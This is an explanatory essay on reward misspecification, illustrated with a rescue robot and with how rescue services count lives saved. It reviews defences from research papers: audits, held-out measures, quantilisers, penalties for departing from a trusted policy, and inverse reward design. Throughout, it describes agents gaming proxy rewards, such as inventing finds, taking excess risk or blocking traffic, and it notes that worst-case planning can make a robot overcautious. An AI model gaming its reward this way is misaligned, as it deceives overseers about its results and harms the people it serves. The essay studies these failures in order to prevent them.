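The way crews choose which spots to check can also undermine the score. Suppose they check only spots that the robot rates above 20%, and unchecked spots carry no penalty. If a spot has a 50% chance of holding a person, a robot that honestly reports 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25, while one that reports 10% avoids both the check and the penalty. The score rewards honesty only if crews also check some of the spots that the robot rates as unlikely.

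Survival forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If the robot estimates that a trapped man has a 5% chance of surviving, the crew may dig elsewhere, and his death would then make the forecast look accurate.

### How the US Coast Guard measures rescue

Human rescue services have long tried to measure lives saved. The U.S. Coast Guard reports the percentage of people in imminent danger whom it saves:

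people saved / (people saved + people lost after notification + people unaccounted for)

It excludes people who died before it was notified, and any incident with eleven or more people saved, lost or unaccounted for.

In the building with thirty people, this formula would correctly favour the west wing. The eight trapped people are in imminent danger, so a robot would score 2/8 (25%) for going east and 6/8 (75%) for going west. But the U.S. Coast Guard acknowledges that deciding whether somebody was saved or merely assisted can be subjective. If staff recorded everyone the robot found as saved, and there were no limit on the size of an incident, the scores would be 18/24 (75%) for the east and 8/10 (80%) for the west, shrinking the gap from 50 percentage points to 5.

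The distinction between saving people and assisting them could greatly affect the number reported as saved. For 2025, the U.S. Coast Guard reported 5,220 lives saved and more than 19,437 people assisted. Counting a tenth of the people assisted as saved would raise the number saved by about 37%.

Excluding large incidents stops one disaster from dominating a year's results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the measure in *Non-Homeland Security Performance Measures Are Generally Sound, but Opportunities for Improvement Exist* (2006) and found that 98% of cases involved ten or fewer people saved or lost. But the Coast Guard rescued more than 33,500 people after Hurricane Katrina, and a measure that leaves out large incidents can hide work on that scale. GAO accepted the reason for the exclusion and asked the Coast Guard to disclose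 the exclusion clearly. The same rule would be dangerous as a robot's reward, because the robot would earn nothing for going where the most people were in trouble.

The percentage is also a poor measure of how much a service's work contributes. GAO reports that boats and aircraft spent 22% fewer hours on search and rescue in fiscal year 2003 than before the attacks of September 2001, while the results stayed stable. Better technology and tactics may have made up for the lost hours, but weather and other outside factors also affect the results. GAO recommended publishing further figures, such as the number of cases, alongside the percentage.

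Small changes in how a measure is defined can determine whether a service meets its target. In fiscal year 2008, the U.S. Coast Guard saved 83.6% of people by its old measure, missing a target of 87%, according to its *USCG FY08 Performance Report*. By the replacement measure it saved 76.8%, just above a target of 76%. Part of the gap between the two rates may come from people who were never found, since the current formula includes them in the total and the formula of the late 1990s did not.

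Errors in the data can inflate the percentage too. In an older instruction, the U.S. Coast Guard said its managers thought the records slightly undercounted deaths, which would overstate the share saved. It also said that a surge of migrants stopped at sea had raised the 1994 figure. This change in whom the service encountered raised its score, much as a crowded surface raises a robot's find count.

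A later audit, GAO's *Coast Guard Information System*, found further problems in the rescue records for fiscal years 2014 to 2018. In 26–35% of cases each year, the Coast Guard was recorded as learning of an emergency after it had asked a unit to respond. Officials blamed user error. The Coast Guard did not use these notification times in its published measures, but GAO thought that so many errors cast doubt on the other rescue data.

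The same audit describes how the Coast Guard avoids counting the same life more than once. When several boats and aircraft respond to one emergency, each makes its own record, so the Coast Guard uses the record of the whole case instead of adding up the separate records.

An outside review may not check the data. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2011) reviewed the Coast Guard's results for its annual report on the service's performance but did not verify the figures it received.

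### What the RNLI counts as a life saved

The Royal National Lifeboat Institution (RNLI), a charity that runs lifeboats and beach lifeguards around Britain and Ireland, counts a life as saved if the person would have died without the intervention of the RNLI, the emergency services or a third party (RNLI, 2025).

This definition excludes a swimmer who would have got back to the beach alone. But it compares the rescue with nobody helping at all, so a drowning woman still counts as a life saved even if a fishing boat would have reached her a minute after the lifeboat. The true goal for the rescue robot is narrower, because dogs, neighbours and crews would still be searching without it.

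The narrower comparison can fail to credit a rescue when there are several robots. Suppose two robots reach a trapped man at almost the same time, and either could have saved him alone. Removing one robot would not change the outcome, so neither gets credit, although the man would have died if neither had come. Designers can avoid this by comparing the outcome with the whole team to the outcome with no team.

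Sail-World describes how the RNLI applies its criteria. After each launch, the coxswain, who commands the lifeboat, files a report on the incident and whether the crew saved any lives. Headquarters staff check the report before adding the lives to a central database. According to Sail-World, a life counts as saved only if it is clear that the person would have died without the lifeboat or its crew, which is stricter than the RNLI's published wording. The headquarters check makes casual exaggeration harder, but the staff did not see the rescue, and they work for the same charity.

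Activity is a poor substitute for these judgements. RNLI lifeboats launched 9,141 times in 2024 and 9,058 times in 2025, a fall of 1%, but the number of lives their crews saved fell by 23%, from 352 to 272 (RNLI, 2026).

The fall doesn't show that the crews did worse, because fewer people may have been in mortal danger, which is the RNLI's aim in teaching children to float. A reward based on the number of lives saved would go down when prevention worked, and could encourage a robot to let emergencies develop. The Coast Guard's percentage reduces this problem because an emergency that never happens adds nothing to either part of the fraction.

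### Checking a reward before training

Designers can find some faults in a reward before any robot learns from it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, propose eight checks. Each looks for a particular problem:

- The reward includes hints about how to do the task, with no guarantee that the hints are harmless.
- The reward ranks a clearly worse outcome above a better one.
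- The reward favours more risk than people would accept.
- Trained policies exploit a loophole in the reward.
- The reward omits an outcome that people care about.
- Two parts of the reward measure the same outcome.
- The designers adjusted the reward by trial and error until the robot performed well.
- The designers have not fully described the task, including when a run ends and how much later rewards count.

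The first five are faults, while the last three are warnings that call for a closer look.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to published rewards for self-driving cars. Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven scored a car that crashes halfway through its journey above one that stays parked. All nine scored driving above staying parked even for a car that was only as safe as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

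The find count can also be higher for a worse outcome. Suppose one robot finds three people sitting on the rubble who would have survived without it, then dislodges a slab that kills a fourth person. A second robot never leaves its van. The second robot's outcome is better, but its count is 0 and the first robot's is 3.

The check on risk uses an *indifference point*, the chance of success at which a gamble is worth exactly as much as a safe option:

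value of safe option = *p* × value of success + (1 − *p*) × value of failure

Suppose a robot can take a safe route and find two trapped people, whom crews will save. It could also take a shortcut across a weak floor. If the floor holds, the robot finds three people, and crews save them all. If it collapses, the robot has found only one person whom crews can save, and the falling floor kills two others who would have lived.

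| | Safe route | Floor holds | Floor collapses | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find count | 2 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Lives saved minus lives lost | 2 | 3 | −1 | 75% |

If the floor has a 60% chance of holding, the robot takes the shortcut because the expected number of people found is 2.2, but the expected number of lives saved is only 1.4. Rewarding the robot for the number of people it finds therefore makes it too willing to take risks.

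Subtracting one find for each person the robot kills would fix this example, because the reward for a collapse would become −1. But in the comparison with the parked robot, a search that found three people, saved nobody and killed one would still get a reward of 3 − 1, or 2. The penalty is large enough when every find saves a life, but not when the finds save nobody. Designers therefore need to test a reward on several kinds of search, including ones where doing nothing is best.

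These checks need no training runs, but they cover only the outcomes that someone thinks to compare, so a reward that passes them may still be unsafe.

### Rewards written by trial and error

Designers often write a reward, train a robot, watch what it does and adjust the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way.

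The team studied the practice in a small simulated world, where an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true goal is for it to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

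Booth and colleagues first tested 5,196 such rewards with one learning algorithm under different settings. They ranked the rewards by how well the agent met the true goal, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. When they changed how much later rewards counted or how fast the agent learned, the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.12. When they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A reward that works well for one robot may therefore work badly for another that learns the same task differently.

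The team then gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, though most were students. Of the final rewards, 53% failed to represent the task in at least one layout of the grid. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

Many participants also fitted their reward too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and chose one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms and chose another that scored about 1,000.

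A common mistake was to rate how good each situation was without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative numbers for the other two situations. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, earning 0.3 at every step without ever eating. Similarly, if a designer gives a rescue robot a small reward for each second it spends near a trapped person, the robot may stay beside that person.

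Almost all participants (97%) added hints to the reward, although the algorithms could learn from the true goal alone. But designers can add hints without changing which policies are best, as shown in a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that Booth and colleagues cite. In the simplest version, the robot gains a point for entering a promising room and loses it when it leaves or the search ends. The robot earns nothing by going in and out repeatedly, but it still gets early feedback while it learns.

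The experiments used one toy world and one-hour sessions, so the percentages may not apply to professional teams with months to work. The experiments also date from 2023, and designers can now ask a language model to draft a reward. The draft can still contain the same mistakes, and a designer who requests new versions until one robot performs well is working by trial and error.

Knox and colleagues accept some revisions to a reward. If designers watch a robot search a building and realise that they forgot about urgency, they should change the reward, because they now understand their goal better. Adjusting how much each find counts until one robot does well in one simulated building is riskier. Before relying on such a reward, designers should test it with other learning algorithms and in buildings where the trapped people are far from the entrance.

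## Keeping a measure reliable while it is optimised

A reward that passes every check before training can still have a loophole that nobody thought of. Designers can make the count of people found harder to falsify, limit how hard the robot optimises it, or program the robot to treat its reward as evidence about what they want. These protections take time, or lose some of the good the robot might have done by optimising harder.

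### Separating the search from the count

The robot that searches should not also decide what counts as a find. A second team, an operator or another robot can confirm each report. Keeping the tally on a computer that the searching robot cannot write to also guards against tampering.

Having a second robot check each find helps only if the two robots make different errors. Suppose the first robot mistakes 10% of hot pipes for people. If the second has different sensors and makes its mistakes independently at the same rate, both robots will make the same mistake on only 1% of pipes. If the second runs the same software on the same heat readings, it will repeat nearly all of the first robot's mistakes.

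Requiring two robots to agree on each find means missing some people. If each robot independently detects 80% of the people present, both will detect only 64%, while at least one will detect 96%. Designers can therefore reward only the finds that both robots report, but still send crews to every spot that either one reports.

### Auditing a fraction of the reports

At 15 minutes each, checking all 100 warm spots in the building with thirty people would take a crew 25 hours. Designers could check a random fraction *q* of the reports instead. The robot earns 1 for every report that nobody has shown to be false. A false report that fails a check earns nothing and brings a fine *F*, so a report of bare concrete earns on average

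(1 − *q*) − *qF*

This falls below zero, and the false report stops paying, when

*F* > (1 − *q*) / *q*

| Share of reports checked | False reports stop paying when the fine exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

A huge fine might seem the safe choice, but it would silence honest reports too. A spot may or may not hold a person, and for such spots the audit has the same effect as checking every report and charging a penalty of

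*c* = *q*(1 + *F*) − 1

With 10% of reports checked, the penalty of 0.05 calculated earlier corresponds to a fine of 9.5. The fine must be between 9 and about 10.1. Below 9, the robot gains by inventing people, and above 10.1, it stops reporting the faint spots, where all eight trapped people are. A fine of 9.5 works only if the crews keep to the planned rate of checking. If they check 9% of reports, the robot gains by inventing people, and if they check 11%, it doesn't report the trapped people.

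Designers can avoid this problem by giving no reward for unchecked reports. The robot then receives 1 for a find that a check confirms and loses *c* for one that a check disproves. The average reward for a report is *q* × [*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*], where *p* is again the probability that somebody is there. The audit rate now changes the size of the reward but not whether a report is worth making. However, training takes longer because the robot learns nothing from the nine reports in ten that go unchecked.

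Crews have to choose which reports to check at random, or at least in a way the robot can't predict. If they check mainly near the entrance, the robot can learn to make false reports of people deep in the rubble. Crews have good reason to check the nearest and most likely spots first, so designers would need to add a random sample to those checks.

Ten audits would take a crew two and a half hours, in which it would otherwise save an average of 0.25 lives. That is hard to justify during a rescue, especially since a fine has no effect on a robot that has stopped learning. Audits are more useful in training and exercises, though a rescue service can use a few in the field to judge how far to trust the reports.

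Reports of empty rooms need a different test, because a second search that also finds nobody doesn't show that the first was careful. In an exercise, organisers can hide heated mannequins in some rooms and count how many of those rooms the robot reports as empty.

### Secret, random and held-out measures

Manheim suggests several other ways to make a measure harder to game, mostly with people and organisations in mind. Some of them do little to restrain a learning robot.

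People cannot aim at a measure they do not know, but Manheim warns that secrecy becomes less effective as they receive rewards and work out what earned them. A reinforcement learning algorithm also learns from rewards. It makes whatever behaviour earned reward more likely without needing the formula, so keeping the formula secret does not protect the measure. Secrecy could still stop a manufacturer from building a robot to suit a rescue service's purchasing test.

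Manheim also proposes random weights, which make gaming harder and less rewarding on average. But a robot that maximises its average reward behaves as if it were scored on the average of the possible measures. Suppose a coin toss after each search decides whether the robot earns a point for every living person it found or only for the trapped ones. Its average reward is then the same unscaled mix of rewards that sent the robot east earlier.

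Another option is to decide part of the measure after the search, for example by discarding any component that the robot seems to have exploited. According to Manheim, this delays feedback, can look unfair, and gives whoever chooses the measure a new opportunity for corruption. The appearance of unfairness matters mainly to a company whose contract depends on the score. The delay matters in training, where somebody would have to review thousands of runs.

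Combining several measures helps if no single trick raises them all. Manheim notes that testing students in more subjects does nothing about students who cheat on tests. A rescue robot's find count, its map of the ground covered and its list of empty rooms share a similar weakness because they all depend on the robot's estimate of its own position. The rescue crews' log of where they dug people out would be a better check on the count, since the robot does not produce it.

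Designers can also track a *held-out measure*, which they never use as a reward, such as the number of lives saved in a detailed simulation that runs too slowly for training. If the find count keeps rising while the held-out measure falls, the robot has probably begun to exploit the count, and designers can stop the training or correct the reward.

The highest held-out score tends to overstate how good the policy is, as the highest find count does. Designers who use held-out scores to choose between policies therefore need new buildings or another measure to estimate how well the chosen policy performs.

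### Choosing at random from the better plans

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to limit optimisation itself. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes produces catastrophic results unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe while still producing valuable results. A small search robot is far from capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, but its designers also have to decide how strongly to optimise its reward.

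The simplest limit is a cap on the reward. But if the robot earns nothing after its eighth find, it can still collect all eight from people sitting on the east wing's rubble. Manheim adds that a limit can become a target, as when regulators capped airline crews' duty hours and airlines began scheduling crews close to the cap.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more careful limit called a *quantiliser*. It starts from a trusted policy, such as one that imitates experienced robot operators. It ranks the policy's possible plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top share *s*, keeping the plans as likely relative to each other as they were under the trusted policy. With *s* at 10%, a planner could draw 1,000 plans from the trusted policy, keep the 100 with the highest expected scores and carry out one of those at random.

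The quantiliser picks each plan at most 1/*s* times as often as the trusted policy does, so its expected harm is at most 1/*s* times the trusted policy's, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the top 10% can multiply the expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100.

The earlier search plans, of which one in 500 had a doorway bug that added 10 to its score, show how this works.

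| Share of plans the robot chooses from | Chance of a doorway plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2% | 0 |
| Top 10% | 2% | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Top 0.5% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Top 0.2% | almost 100% | 0 |

Choosing from the top 1% is best here only because doorway plans are no worse than average. If each doorway plan had a true value of −20, choosing from the top 10% would still give about 0.8, but choosing from the top 1% would give about −2.5.

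### Armstrong's objection to quantilisers

Stuart Armstrong objects that designers have no obvious way to set the share of top-scoring plans the robot picks from. They would have to estimate how far the robot can raise its score by harmful means, and how modest its aim must be for it to be likely to find a harmless plan. The robot will often pick a mediocre plan if the share is too large, but a share that is too small may leave only harmful plans. Sometimes no share works because every high-scoring plan is bad.

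The building with thirty people is a case of this last kind. Suppose experienced operators search the east wing half of the time and the west wing the other half, saving an average of four people. The east wing always gives more finds, so the top 50% of plans by find count all go east, and the quantiliser saves two people. It could have saved six, so its loss is four, which is twice the operators' average loss of two and the most the guarantee permits. The quantiliser doesn't prevent this loss because it protects against rare loopholes, and the operators go east half of the time.

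One reply to Armstrong is that designers can set the share according to how much harm they would accept. If operators' searches kill one person per 1,000 searches by disturbing rubble, choosing from the top 10% of plans cannot raise the rate above one per 100. MIRI adds that quantilisers are the best strategies that limit harm in this way. Even with harm limited, the chosen plans may still be mediocre.

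Designers could also calculate the best share if they knew how the errors in the score were distributed. But small mistakes about the largest errors can change the answer greatly, as happened when the doorway plans became worse.

Armstrong instead proposes preserving the features that normally accompany success. In past searches, high find counts probably coincided with crews digging and ambulances leaving full. The robot would raise its count only while that pattern held, which would rule out waiting in a doorway. Armstrong thinks this approach is easier to calibrate with human feedback than a percentage, but acknowledges that it also preserves useless features. If successful searches usually damaged the robots, a robot might damage itself to fit the pattern until somebody told it not to.

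In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) finds that quantilisation has the best available guarantee if the factors missing from the score can do unlimited harm but only limited good. If they can do unlimited good but only limited harm, either imitating the trusted policy or maximising the score has a better guarantee. The number of people found mostly overstates the good a rescue robot does, which favours quantilisation.

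Carey also tested quantilisers on three computer games, using recordings of human play as the trusted policy. In one game, a simulated one-legged robot had to keep hopping forwards, but its reward depended on how far it leaned forwards. An agent trained to maximise this reward leaned over and fell. In all three games, quantilisers got a better true score than agents that maximised the proxy.

Quantilisers did less well against plain imitation of the human players. A quantiliser based on the top 1% of recordings clearly beat imitation in the hopping game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. This may be partly because there were too few examples. Carey had 380 recordings of the pinball game, so the top tenth contained only 38.

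Quantilisers also work poorly when a robot makes many decisions in a row. If it chooses from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the trusted policy, so the limit gives practically no protection. The robot should therefore choose a whole search plan at once. This is easy for a planner that has a list of plans to choose from, but a discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation, describes training a quantiliser as an open problem.

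### Penalising departure from a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, uses a trusted policy in a way that suits training better. Designers usually choose a proxy because it goes with their goal in the behaviour they have in mind. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward across everything the trusted policy does. Training can lead the robot into situations that this policy seldom meets, where the correlation may break down. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

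proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − *r*²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy, and χ² measures how differently the new policy behaves:

χ² = [sum of (new share)² / (trusted share)] − 1

Each share is the proportion of time that a policy spends taking a given action in a given situation. χ² is zero if the two policies behave identically, and it grows quickly if the new policy spends much of its time on something the trusted policy rarely did. The penalty is smaller when the correlation is closer.

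The earlier robot, with ten hours of battery, finds more people per hour on the surface but saves more lives per hour deep in the rubble. If its clumsy starting policy is the trusted policy, the correlation *r* is 0.52, σ is 0.92 and λ is 0.78.

| Policy | Surface hours | Deep hours | Wasted hours | Finds | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Highest count, no penalty | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1.0 |
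| Highest count minus penalty | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 26 | 1.4 |

With the penalty, the robot still does some deep searching because the trusted policy split its time equally between deep and surface searching. Ten hours of deep searching would save 3.0 lives, but neither the find count nor the trusted policy would lead the robot to do that.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. In the traffic task, some self-driving cars earned reward for the average speed of all traffic, while the true goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, the cars blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

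| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every task, but in the pandemic task it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and designers who could measure the true reward that easily would have less need for a proxy.

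Developers of chatbots already use a related penalty, which compares the probabilities of actions at each step. For a robot that moves around, small differences at each step can add up. If the trusted policy turns towards the surface half of the time at each of five junctions, it does so at all five in 3% of searches, compared with 17% for a policy that turns that way 70% of the time. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin each time led to dangerous glucose levels, and a penalty on individual actions brought no improvement over the trusted policy. A penalty that compares how often each situation occurs avoids this problem.

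Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward, so designers who know *r* can confirm that a new policy is no worse than the trusted one, but they cannot promise that it will be better. The proof also covers only policies that stay within situations the trusted policy sometimes meets. If human operators never drive the robot into narrow voids, the penalty for entering one is in theory infinite, so the robot cannot learn to search the places where it would be most useful.

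Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In the battery example, their formula gives 7.5 surface hours and 2.5 deep hours, saving 1.5 lives. In their experiments, the method generally outperformed the earlier one in the worst case and remained competitive on the actual true reward.

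The method still needs a value for *r*, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They searched for suitable values and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They also found that the original method's policies sometimes entered situations the trusted policy never met, because the program that estimates the difference between policies had too little training. In the chatbot task, combining several reward models brought only a limited improvement over the trusted policy, which is further evidence that adding measures is not enough.

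### Treating the reward as evidence

In all these methods, the robot takes its reward as given. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should instead use the reward as evidence about what its designers want. They assume that designers tend to write a reward that leads to good behaviour *in the situations they had in mind*. The robot can then work backwards:

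P(goal given written reward) ∝ P(goal) × exp(β × *v*) / *Z*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". *P*(goal) is the probability the robot gave this goal beforehand. *v* is how well the behaviour that the written reward produces in training serves the goal, and *Z* adjusts for how well the designers could have done with other rewards. β represents how good the designers are at writing rewards.

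Suppose the designers trained the robot only in buildings where everyone lay under rubble. A reward for finding any living person and a reward for finding only trapped people would have produced the same behaviour there, so the written reward gives no reason to prefer one goal to the other. If the robot then enters a building with thirty people and finds some of them sitting in the open, it should treat either goal as possibly the one the designers intended.

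Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then have the robot choose the plan whose lowest possible score is highest. Going east scores 18 under one goal and 2 under the other, while going west scores 8 or 6. The robot goes west because its lowest possible score there is 6, compared with 2 for going east.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated world where a robot's designer had planned for dirt and grass but not for lava. A robot that took its reward literally often drove through the lava, because the reward included no penalty for it. A robot that used inverse reward design mostly avoided the lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when a classifier had first labelled every patch of ground as one of the familiar types. A rescue robot whose detector labels everything as "person" or "rubble" could likewise fail to notice something new.

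Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid good surprises, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. If no training building had a flooded basement, the robot may stay out of one even when people are alive on its stairs. Every collapsed building is unfamiliar in some way, so an overcautious robot might search very little.

The method can also fail if the designers were less careful than the robot assumes. Suppose one training building had ten people on the surface in one wing and three trapped people in the other, and nobody noticed that the robot went to the first wing and ignored the second. With β at 1 and the two goals equally likely beforehand, the robot would infer about a 5% chance that its designers cared only about trapped people. With β at 0.1, it would infer a 39% chance. The designers have to supply β, and those who overlooked the mistake are likely to set it too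 high. The method also fails if the true goal is not among those the robot considers, however much evidence the robot has.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a way to depend less on any one reward. Designers write a separate reward for each environment, such as an apartment block or a factory, and the robot treats them together as evidence about a single goal. This method made the designers' work easier and improved the robot's performance.

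The robot can also ask a person for guidance. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes systems that ask about the situations where the reward is most uncertain. Armstrong suggests that a robot should start with small departures from familiar behaviour and become less cautious as people respond. In a rescue, asking whether people on the surface matter as much as trapped ones could redirect the whole search. But an operator cannot answer a question about every unfamiliar room, and a robot that loses radio contact under the rubble has to decide without an answer.
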